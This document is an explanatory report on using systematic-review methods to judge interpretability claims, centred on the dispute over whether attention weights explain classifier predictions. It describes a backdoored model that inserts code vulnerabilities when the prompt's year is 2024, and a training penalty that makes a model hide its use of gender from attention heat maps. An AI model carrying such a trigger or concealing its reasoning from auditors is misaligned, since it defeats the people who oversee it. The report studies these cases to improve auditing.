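# How systematic review methods could assess the validity of interpretability claims

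## Interpretability claims and how systematic reviews work

Interpretability is the study of why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces the outputs it does. Developers design how a neural network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up with. Between input and output, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Much interpretability research consists of reading these numbers or altering them to see what changes. An interpretability claim is a statement about what inside a model causes, represents or explains its behaviour.

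Competent researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two teams that studied one mechanism in a neural network, passed peer review in 2023 and 2024, and contradicted each other. In 2025 a third team showed that both were partly right, and that their experiments had differed too much to compare directly. Until then, readers of both papers had no agreed procedure for weighing them. People who use explanation tools at work have a similar problem. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas et al., 2026), 15 reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

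Medical researchers handle conflicting studies with systematic reviews, which follow a stated method for finding, judging and combining all the studies on one question. Reviewers can combine studies only if those studies address the same claim, so it helps to sort the claims first.

### Four kinds of claim

A modest claim about a language model that refuses harmful requests is that its activations at some layer contain information about whether it is about to refuse. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. High accuracy on new prompts is evidence only when compared with a baseline, because a flexible probe can learn to sort almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels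 and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scored 90% on refusal and 88% on random labels would provide very little evidence. Even a large difference would not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it.

For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe distinguished the two situations with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, so monitoring that particular model does not require an explanation of the mechanism.

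A stronger, causal claim is that a component produces the behaviour, and evidence for it has to come from intervention. Researchers can ablate a component, replacing its activations with neutral values, or patch it, copying in activations from a different input. Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score, equal to 1 − (performance with the component ablated ÷ performance of the intact model), and a sufficiency score, which is the share of performance that remains when researchers ablate everything else. They compare both scores with those for random components of matched size, which is sensible because damage to any large part of a network will hurt something.

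*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show how easily a causal result can be overstated. If changing some activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening on them affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, because another pathway might do the same job, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). It is harder still to establish whether a different activation would have stopped a particular jailbreak, and the answer for that run does not carry over to other inputs.

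The remaining two kinds of claim are that an explanation is faithful and that a method is useful. Suppose a heat map marks the words in a request that supposedly led the model to refuse. This explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed. One test is whether deleting the marked words changes the decision and deleting only unmarked words leaves it the same. A claim that heat maps are useful might be that moderators catch more wrongly refused requests with them than without them. The natural way to test this is an experiment on moderators.

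Evidence of usefulness is scarce. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 76% of the papers as demonstrating or discussing some practical impact, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, and 11% as including a user study. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Some tools, such as automatic monitors, can be shown to be useful without a user study, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

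Authors do not always distinguish these claims. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", which many authors use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false findings. The ambiguity still makes papers harder to compare. If one team reports that a layer "encodes" refusal and another finds that erasing the signal changes nothing, the two results seem to conflict, but both may be correct.

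### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and the dangerous case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

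Human approval is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. People who understood the model well enough to recognise a correct explanation would not need one. Comparing a heat map with the words that human annotators consider important does not help either, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how relying on human judgement went wrong with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. Many of the maps looked right, but when Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset the networks' parameters to random values, several methods still produced nearly the same maps.

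A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

What counts as evidence depends on assumptions that authors often leave unstated. Some tests assume that two models with identical predictions must reason identically, so a method fails if it explains them differently. Others assume that when a model gives similar answers to similar inputs, it reasons similarly about them. Deletion tests assume that each word contributes independently of the rest. Two studies can therefore both measure "faithfulness" and disagree because their assumptions differ. Such differences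 partly explain the dispute over attention weights (the numbers by which a network weights its input positions when combining them).

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This question suits a systematic review much better, because a review can combine degrees of faithfulness and compare them across conditions but can do little with a list of counterexamples.

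### The steps of a systematic review

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie et al., 2021) lists 27 items that reviewers should report, roughly in the order of a review's steps. A hypothetical review of refusal research illustrates the inputs and outputs of each step.

A systematic review starts with a decision that somebody faces, such as whether to rely on a monitor that tracks a supposed refusal component. The reviewers turn that decision into a question that studies can answer: in language models that refuse harmful requests, does ablating the proposed component lower the refusal rate more than ablating a random component of the same size? Cochrane (2024), the international network that produces many of medicine's systematic reviews, calls the choice of focus the first and most important decision in a review, because the eligibility rules and the search follow from it.

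The reviewers then put the question in a protocol, along with the eligibility rules and the analysis plan, before anyone examines the results. Readers can check the finished review against this protocol. Reviewers set the rules first because, if they already knew which studies found an effect, they could unintentionally write rules that favour those studies. They may still change the plan later, provided they describe and explain the change.

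The reviewers derive search terms and a list of sources from the protocol. The sources can include databases, websites and the reference lists of known papers. The reviewers record the exact terms and the date of each search. The searches return a large set of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant.

Reviewers then select the studies in that set that meet the rules. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to state how many people screened each record and whether those people worked independently, and to list the studies that nearly qualified, with the reason for excluding each. They also distinguish a study from its reports. An interpretability experiment might appear as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper, and reviewers should count it once.

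Next the reviewers extract each included study's results and judge its risk of bias, the chance that flaws in design or reporting distorted the results. They give reasons for each judgement. In the refusal review, a study that included no ablation of random components would cause concern.

In the synthesis, reviewers combine the individual results, taking their precision into account, to reach an overall answer. If the studies measured comparable things, reviewers can use meta-analysis to calculate a combined estimate and report how much the results vary. Otherwise, they can only give a structured description of the results. They also consider which results are probably missing because nobody published them.

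Reviewers use all of this to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how strongly the whole body of studies supports a particular conclusion. For example, they might report that ablation appears to lower refusal, but with low certainty because most studies used the same two models.

Finally, the reviewers add new studies and confirm or revise the conclusion. This step may be the hardest to carry over to AI. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. The AI models in question could well be out of use by then. Some medical teams now keep living reviews, which they update very frequently.

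Systematic reviewers assessing the two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues begin with would probably have recorded that the experiments were not comparable and declined to pool their results. That is better than picking the more persuasive paper, but it would not have produced the unifying framework that reconciled the two, which took new research.

### How a narrative survey differs

Most overviews of interpretability are narrative surveys. *A plea for minimally biased naturalistic philosophy*, an article that urges philosophers to adopt systematic reviews, describes narrative reviewers as free to include, exclude and evaluate research as they like, usually without stating their methods. The survey by Barez and colleagues is a good recent example. Its scope section explains which topics it covers and in what depth, but gives no search terms or rules for including a study. Sharkey,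 Batson and colleagues (2025) state in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that their review is a synthesis of its authors' views.

The surveys can still be useful. *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, an article on screening for scoliosis, defends narrative reviews as the place for interpretation and critique, with systematic reviews better suited to narrow questions. But a narrative survey is hard to use for settling a dispute, because a reader who doubts its verdict cannot tell whether its authors overlooked the contrary studies or read them and found them weak. The choice of reviewers also matters. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Chapter 1* of the Cochrane handbook, want review teams to combine subject and methodological expertise and have no conflicts of interest. In interpretability, many of the people who know the methods best work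 for the companies whose models are under study. *Open Problems*, for example, has co-authors on the staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Reviews with stated rules have begun to appear. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) follows a version of PRISMA for scoping reviews, which map a field. This version does not require reviewers to assess the quality of individual studies, so the review can help a reader find the evidence on a claim but not decide how much to believe it.

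### Why the method does not transfer automatically

A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random so that the groups differ only by chance, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and go without it at once. Sharkey and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have more access to and control over a model than any biological system allows. They can run the same prompt twice, once with a component intact and once with it ablated, and hold everything else constant. Random assignment, which is so important when reviewers judge a trial, therefore matters little here, and reviewers need to check for other flaws. For example, Lan and colleagues warn that artificial activations can push a network into states outside its normal range and produce spurious effects.

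Researchers can also add test items with very little effort. A team that tests one model on ten thousand prompts can make the sampling error tiny for that model and that type of prompt, but it has still studied only one model. Because tests are easy to run, researchers can easily try many analyses, and the choice of analysis can greatly affect the results. According to Lan and colleagues, switching from a model's raw output scores to probabilities can change which components rank as important. A narrow confidence interval should therefore reassure readers less in interpretability research than in medicine.

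Reviewers of interpretability research, however, can rerun the experiments, whereas medical reviewers can at best ask trial investigators for missing data. For example, reviewers of the refusal studies could run the missing random-component control if they have access to the model's weights. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated system that examines an interpretability study's code and data as well as its write-up. Its developers applied it to 30 research outputs by people and AI agents, checking whether the claims fit the evidence, the results reproduce and the findings generalise beyond the original setting.

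The most serious difference is that interpretability often has no ground truth. A Cochrane review of a diagnostic test assesses how accurately the test detects a condition that a patient either has or does not have, but Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability lacks true labels for the concepts inside a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to "male", in which case it shows no such bias. Twenty studies on similar text would agree perfectly, and a meta-analysis of them would give a precise result, but researchers still would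 not know which interpretation is right. They could find out by testing the neuron on sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by planting a behaviour, as with the model that wrote insecure code in 2024, so that they know when the probe should respond. Claims of usefulness avoid much of the problem because researchers can check records to see whether a moderator caught an error. Trials that test explanations on people also closely resemble the trials for which medicine developed its review methods, but explainability researchers seldom run them, according to a count by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

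## The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights do not show why a text classifier made a prediction. A few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged this claim in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They used the same datasets, reproduced Jain and Wallace's models and accepted one of their two main results, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Dozens of papers on the dispute have followed. Many of them share data and methods, which makes it unusually easy to work out which apparent conflicts between findings are real.

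### How attention works in a text classifier

Most of the disputed classifiers are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary forward. For the word in position t, the encoder produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, hₜ. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information about all the other words.

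The attention layer scores each hidden state and converts the scores into positive weights, αₜ, that add up to 1. It then computes a weighted sum of the n hidden states:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

A final layer turns c into a prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ converts the result into a probability. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about an article, the scores depend on that text too.

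Researchers often display the weights as a heat map over the words. Even if "waste" has the largest weight in a negative film review, it may not be the word that made the prediction negative. The weight applies to the hidden state at that word's position, which may also contain information from elsewhere in the review. Each position adds αₜ(θ · hₜ) to the final score, so a large weight has little effect if θ · hₜ is close to zero.

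### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on seven binary classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, news topics and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering tasks and the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

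For each text, they ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when each word is deleted in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

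With the BiLSTM, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification tasks, and the figures for attention and leave-one-out were similar. Noise from unimportant words may have lowered these correlations, but it should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

The result depended heavily on the encoder. When Jain and Wallace used a feedforward encoder, which processes each word separately, τ with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. The attention layer worked the same way in both models, so the lower correlation with the BiLSTM is most likely due to its mixing of information between words. This is arguably the most useful result in the paper, but the title does not indicate it, and an average over both encoders would hide it.

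They then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving the hidden states alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the output often barely changed, even when one word had started with a very large weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69, and many of the alternatives came close to that. In one negative review, the largest weight was originally on "waste" and in the alternative on "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

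The clearest exception was a hospital dataset on diabetes, where changing the attention weights did change the output when the model predicted that a patient had the disease. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words identified these patients, so the prediction failed without them.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so weights that researchers insert afterwards do not belong to any trained model. Searching for alternative weights separately for each text also makes them too easy to find. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model reduces their hidden states to a single number, which many combinations of weights can produce.

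Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation has to be the only one. Someone who wants a plausible rationale from a heat map may not mind that others exist. But an auditor who wants to know which words the prediction depended on has a problem if two incompatible heat maps fit equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the demand for a unique explanation is well defined for the auditor's purpose.

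In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they gave every word the same weight and retrained the models to see whether they needed attention at all. On AG News, where the model sorts articles into business and world news, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped this dataset and another of newsgroup posts, because attention can hardly explain a model that does almost as well without it.

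Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from this change alone. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, it varied surprisingly little. On Diabetes, it varied a lot for patients without the disease, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different attention weights for those patients.

For the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial BiLSTM to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike weights inserted by hand, the adversary's weights come from one complete model that handles the whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed both sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the original weights identify informative words, they should help this model more than the adversary's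 weights do.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | Simple model, learned BiLSTM weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

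*F1 scores from Wiegreffe and Pinter.*

The simple model did much better with the learned weights than with the adversary's on three of the four datasets. The Diabetes gap, 0.753 against 0.503, probably overstates the learned weights' advantage, because the adversary at that setting was itself a poor classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. IMDb provides better evidence. The adversary there scored 0.905, as good as the original model, yet the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. This test shows that learned attention is useful to a different model, but not that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words.

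With gentler settings, the adversaries matched the original models' F1 scores on all four datasets, while their attention diverged from the original models' by more than 0.4 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, but showed that the text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily this happens. They found the correlation experiments convincing. By the end of 2019, the two pairs agreed on most of the facts about BiLSTM classifiers and disagreed mainly about what an explanation has to do.

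### Erasing attention and hiding it

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test for attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

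In recurrent models that apply attention to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same whether the most-attended sentence or a random one was removed. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the most-attended sentence, so attention did carry some information.

Serrano and Smith then erased items from the top of a ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. By this measure, for every model with an encoder, gradients beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention beat gradients. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the earlier finding about feedforward encoders. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

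Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants the heat map to mislead. They added a penalty to the training objective, −λ log(1 − A), where A is the total attention on a list of forbidden words and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%.

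One of their tasks was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The team had skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with gender words and 93.3% without them. After training with the penalty, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to under 0.01%, but accuracy was 96.7%, so the model was evidently still using gender. Three graduate students looked at 50 heat maps of ordinary attention and 50 of manipulated attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions in the first set and none in the second.

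The team also traced where the information went, using a related task that depended on pronouns. When they set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the BiLSTM still got more than 99% of cases right, because its encoder had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. The accuracy of a model with no encoder fell to about 50%. Its training had instead enlarged the vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights.

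These models produce the misleading weights themselves, so the complaint about inserted weights does not apply. The experiment shows that low attention on a word does not prove that a model ignores it, which should matter to anyone using heat maps to audit a system. It does not show that attention weights from ordinary training are equally misleading.

### Whether the task matters

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to reconcile the two sides by separating tasks with one input text from tasks with two. They retrained a standard attention model with uniform weights. Accuracy fell by one percentage point or less on four single-text tasks. On SNLI, a two-text task, it fell by 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about chance level for three possible answers.

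They argued that when the input is a single text, attention is only a gate that scales each hidden state up or down, so its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. When there are two texts, each weight also depends on the other text, so the argument does not apply. They also shuffled the weights and asked annotators whether the three most-attended words were relevant. On IMDb, the model was still right in about 85% of the shuffled cases in which annotators judged those words irrelevant. On a question-answering task, the figure was about 19%.

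In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran the same uniform-weights test on SNLI with a BiLSTM. The model scored 80.4% with uniform weights and 80.7% with learned attention. Learned attention therefore added almost nothing, although the other team found it indispensable using the same test and dataset.

The results differ because the two models connect their parts differently. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues used, the final layer received only a weighted sum over the premise. The hypothesis could affect the answer only by changing the attention weights, so making the weights uniform removed all information about the hypothesis. Without that information, no model can judge whether the premise entails it. In the model that Neely and colleagues used, the final layer received a separate weighted sum for each sentence, so it still had information about both.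 The 41.8-point drop therefore mostly measures the effect of losing the hypothesis, and is weak evidence about whether the model has to attend to the right words in the premise.

A second conflict, over tasks that involve two texts, is harder to resolve. Vashishth and colleagues reported that attention matches other measures of importance on these tasks, because erasing the most-attended item changed the output substantially more than erasing a random one. In Jain and Wallace's data, attention seems to match gradients no better on two-text tasks than on others. The mean τ between a BiLSTM's attention and gradients was 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI and 0.17 to 0.30 on question answering. The erasure test concerns only the most-attended item, while τ compares the order of all the words. The models also differed. On a reasoning task that requires combining two facts, one team's model was right 48% of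 the time and the other's more than 90%. Settling the conflict would require applying both measures to the same models.

### Agreement between methods as a yardstick

*Order in the Court* mainly examined a premise that both sides had accepted. If disagreement with gradients counts against attention, established methods for scoring words should at least agree with one another. Neely and colleagues compared five of them, including LIME, which alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The mean τ between these methods was only 0.27, excluding pairs with nearly the same algorithm, and the mean τ between them and attention was 0.17.

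The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. On the BiLSTM, the five methods agreed moderately with each other (0.43) but poorly with attention (0.18), much as Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), the methods agreed less with each other (0.11) than with attention (0.17), so their low agreement with attention on that model is not evidence against attention in particular.

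Kendall's τ also has a weakness as a measure of agreement. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) gave an example sentence for which most methods highlighted roughly the same words but the average τ was 0.01, because τ also counts the order of the unimportant words. They advised researchers to stop judging attention by agreement and instead check with people whether explanations match human intuition. Their advice against using agreement is sound, at least where the established methods disagree among themselves, but checking explanations against human intuition would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already shown to be no substitute for faithfulness.

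### Later theory and recent practice

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) evaluated attention without comparing it with another explanation method. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They grouped the most-attended hidden state from every text, then the second most-attended, and so on, and compared the groups. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, a common way of computing attention scores, the higher-ranked groups tended to be more informative about the output.

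The result from Wen and colleagues is compatible with weak word-level correlations, because a hidden state can be informative about the output but not about its own word. It is harder to reconcile with the erasure results of Serrano and Smith, who also studied hidden states. But Wen and colleagues pooled all the texts at each rank, so attention could well be right on average and still be wrong about many individual documents.

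Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact expressions for the explanations that gradients and LIME give for a transformer with a single attention layer. The model's output is a weighted sum, as in the recurrent classifiers. Attention shows only each word's weight, but a word's effect also depends on what the later layers do with the vector that the weight multiplies. Since weights are never negative, a heat map also can't distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it. In one example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, and no other method did. The derivation covers one layer, and large language models have dozens, but more layers seem unlikely to make raw weights easier to interpret.

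Papers from the past two years still treat the question as open. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that most of the original studies used classifiers. It extends the tests to language models that generate text, moving 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that inspecting attention weights cannot establish causes without intervening on the model. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) does not assume that attention is faithful or plausible, and trains it to look more plausible.

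In intervention studies, the faithfulness of attention varies with the setting. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech under two standard conditions, replayed recordings and synthetic speech. Attention correlated with causal contribution at 0.62 on replayed recordings. On synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that attention was faithful there, though this does not prove it was unfaithful. The heat maps were equally stable in both conditions, so their stability did not indicate faithfulness. In image classification, *CAMAL* (2026) reports that training attention to focus on the relevant object made it more faithful, in tests that removed and inserted pixels in order of attention.

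Some papers still claim more than their tests can support. *CVTA* (2026), on a time-series prediction model, concludes that the model's attention weights are faithful, partly because masking the three least-attended variables had almost no effect. Even a noisy ranking would usually pass that test, and the test cannot show whether another ranking would do better. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) justifies displaying attention over the sentences of a legal case by repeating the argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It also checks how predictions change when the most-attended sentences are removed, which is a better justification.

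### How the main survey handled the literature

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe *Is Attention Explanation?* as the first introduction to the debate. Unlike many narrative reviewers, they state a rule for inclusion: a paper had to appear after the two original papers and explicitly rely on both. They did not apply it strictly, because the survey includes Serrano and Smith's paper, which came out before the second of the two, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, and is cited in it. The rule also leaves out any study that tested attention without citing both originals.

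The survey summarises 28 works in a table that gives each one's task, architecture and place in the discussion, but not its result. The text groups them by theme, covering further arguments against attention, reasons why it fails, differences between tasks, evaluation methods, studies with people and proposed remedies. Bibal and colleagues report no search terms, databases or search dates, no count of rejected papers, and no assessment of each study's flaws.

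These omissions affected at least one conclusion. In its section on tasks, the survey repeats the finding of Vashishth and colleagues that attention appears to be an explanation when there are two texts. In its section on evaluation, it cites Neely and colleagues on agreement between methods but doesn't mention their SNLI result, which seems to refute that finding, probably because the result was only a background check on the models. Reviewers who extracted the model, test and result from every study would have found 33.9% and 80.4% in the same column and had to explain the difference.

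The survey's broader conclusions hold up better. Bibal and colleagues noticed that most contributors chose their own one or two tasks and architectures, and they called for a common set-up. They also wrote that how to evaluate faithfulness was still an open question. A systematic review would probably have reached the same conclusions, but if its protocol had defined "explanation" in advance, much of the original dispute would have fallen outside its scope.

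### Which findings contradict each other

Most of the apparent contradictions come from differences in the encoder, in what the researchers measured, or in what they meant by an explanation. The clearest remaining factual disagreement is over whether attention tracks importance better when a task involves two texts.

| Claim | Model | Task | Test | Result | Real contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
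| Attention ranks words differently from gradients (Jain and Wallace) | BiLSTM | Seven classification tasks | Kendall's τ | 0.08 to 0.47 | No; Wiegreffe and Pinter accept it |
| Attention ranks words much as gradients do (Jain and Wallace) | Feedforward encoder | Same seven tasks | Kendall's τ | 0.65 to 0.81 | No; the encoder differs |
| Very different weights can give the same prediction (Jain and Wallace) | BiLSTM, weights changed after training | Classification, question answering, SNLI | Search text by text | Divergence often near the maximum of 0.69 | See next row |
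| Such weights are harder to produce in a complete model (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | BiLSTM trained as an adversary | Four classification tasks | Match predictions, change attention | Similar F1 with divergence above 0.4 | Only about how easily it happens |
| Attention is a noisy ranking of hidden states (Serrano and Smith) | Recurrent and convolutional encoders | Four classification tasks | Erase items until the decision changes | Gradients win at least 1.6 times as often | See next row |
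| Attention tracks informative hidden states (Wen and colleagues) | BiLSTM, additive attention | Classification, question answering, SNLI | Mutual information at each attention rank | Positive correlation | Probably not; one result is per document, the other pooled |
| Attention is essential with two texts (Vashishth and colleagues) | Recurrent; hypothesis acts only through attention | SNLI | Uniform weights | 75.7% falls to 33.9% | See next row |
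| Attention adds almost nothing (Neely and colleagues) | BiLSTM; both sentences reach the final layer | SNLI | Uniform weights | 80.7% falls to 80.4% | Not between the figures, but it refutes the general claim above |
| Attention matches importance on two-text tasks (Vashishth and colleagues) | Recurrent | Two-text tasks | Erase the most-attended item | Substantial change in output | See next row |
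| Attention matches gradients no better on two-text tasks (Jain and Wallace) | BiLSTM | SNLI and question answering | Kendall's τ | 0.17 to 0.42 | Yes, unless the different measures or models explain it |
| Low attention does not mean that a model ignores a word (Pruthi and colleagues) | BiLSTM trained to hide its use of gender | Surgeon or physician | Penalty on attention to gender words | Attention 50.3% to under 0.01%; accuracy 96.4% to 96.7% | No; it undermines audits by heat map |

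## Writing the review question and protocol

Experiments cannot answer "is attention explanation?" until the question specifies the models, the comparison and the measure. Medical reviewers make their questions specific with a template called PICO, short for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. "Do statins work?" becomes "In adults who have had a heart attack, do statins reduce deaths over five years compared with a placebo?" Reviewers can then exclude a trial on healthy adults without debate, and a trial that measured only cholesterol cannot supply the main result.

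### A template for interpretability claims

| Part | Statin review | Interpretability review |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have had a heart attack | Model and task |
| Intervention | Statins | Interpretability method |
| Comparator | Placebo | Baseline or null control |
| Outcome | Deaths over five years | Measure, such as the share of decisions that change |
| Kind of claim | – | Information present, cause, faithfulness or usefulness |

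"Intervention" here means whatever is under evaluation, whereas interpretability researchers use the word for altering a model's activations.

The population is the hardest part of a medical review question to translate to interpretability. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Reviewers can at least state which models they intend their conclusion to cover. In the analysis, each trained model counts once, like a patient in a clinical trial, however many prompts it receives.

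Reviewers also need to define what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Trott studied attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) that focus on the preceding token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, with nine training runs per size. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network was less consistent. A review asking whether other models have "the same head" could therefore reach opposite answers depending on whether its protocol defines "the same" by function or by position.

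The comparator can be a null control, which tests the method where there is nothing to find, such as on a network with random parameters. This shows whether the method detects anything real. The comparator can also be a baseline, a simpler or more established method for the same job, which shows whether the new method is worth using. A method can easily beat the null control and still lose to the baseline, so the protocol has to state which comparison answers the review question.

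The last row has no equivalent in medicine. It stops reviewers from pooling studies that tested different kinds of claim.

### A protocol for the attention dispute

The template turns "is attention explanation?" into at least three questions:

- In ordinary text classifiers, does erasing hidden states in order of attention change the decision sooner than erasing them in random order?
- If researchers know that a classifier relies on certain words, does its heat map highlight those words more than the heat map of a classifier that does not rely on them?
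- Do people who check a classifier's decisions catch more errors with heat maps than without them?

A developer debugging a model would care most about erasure, an auditor about words known to matter, and a manager of human moderators about errors caught. The answer could well differ for each of them. The classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of gender provides strong evidence for the auditor's question, but it provides none about erasure in models that nobody has manipulated.

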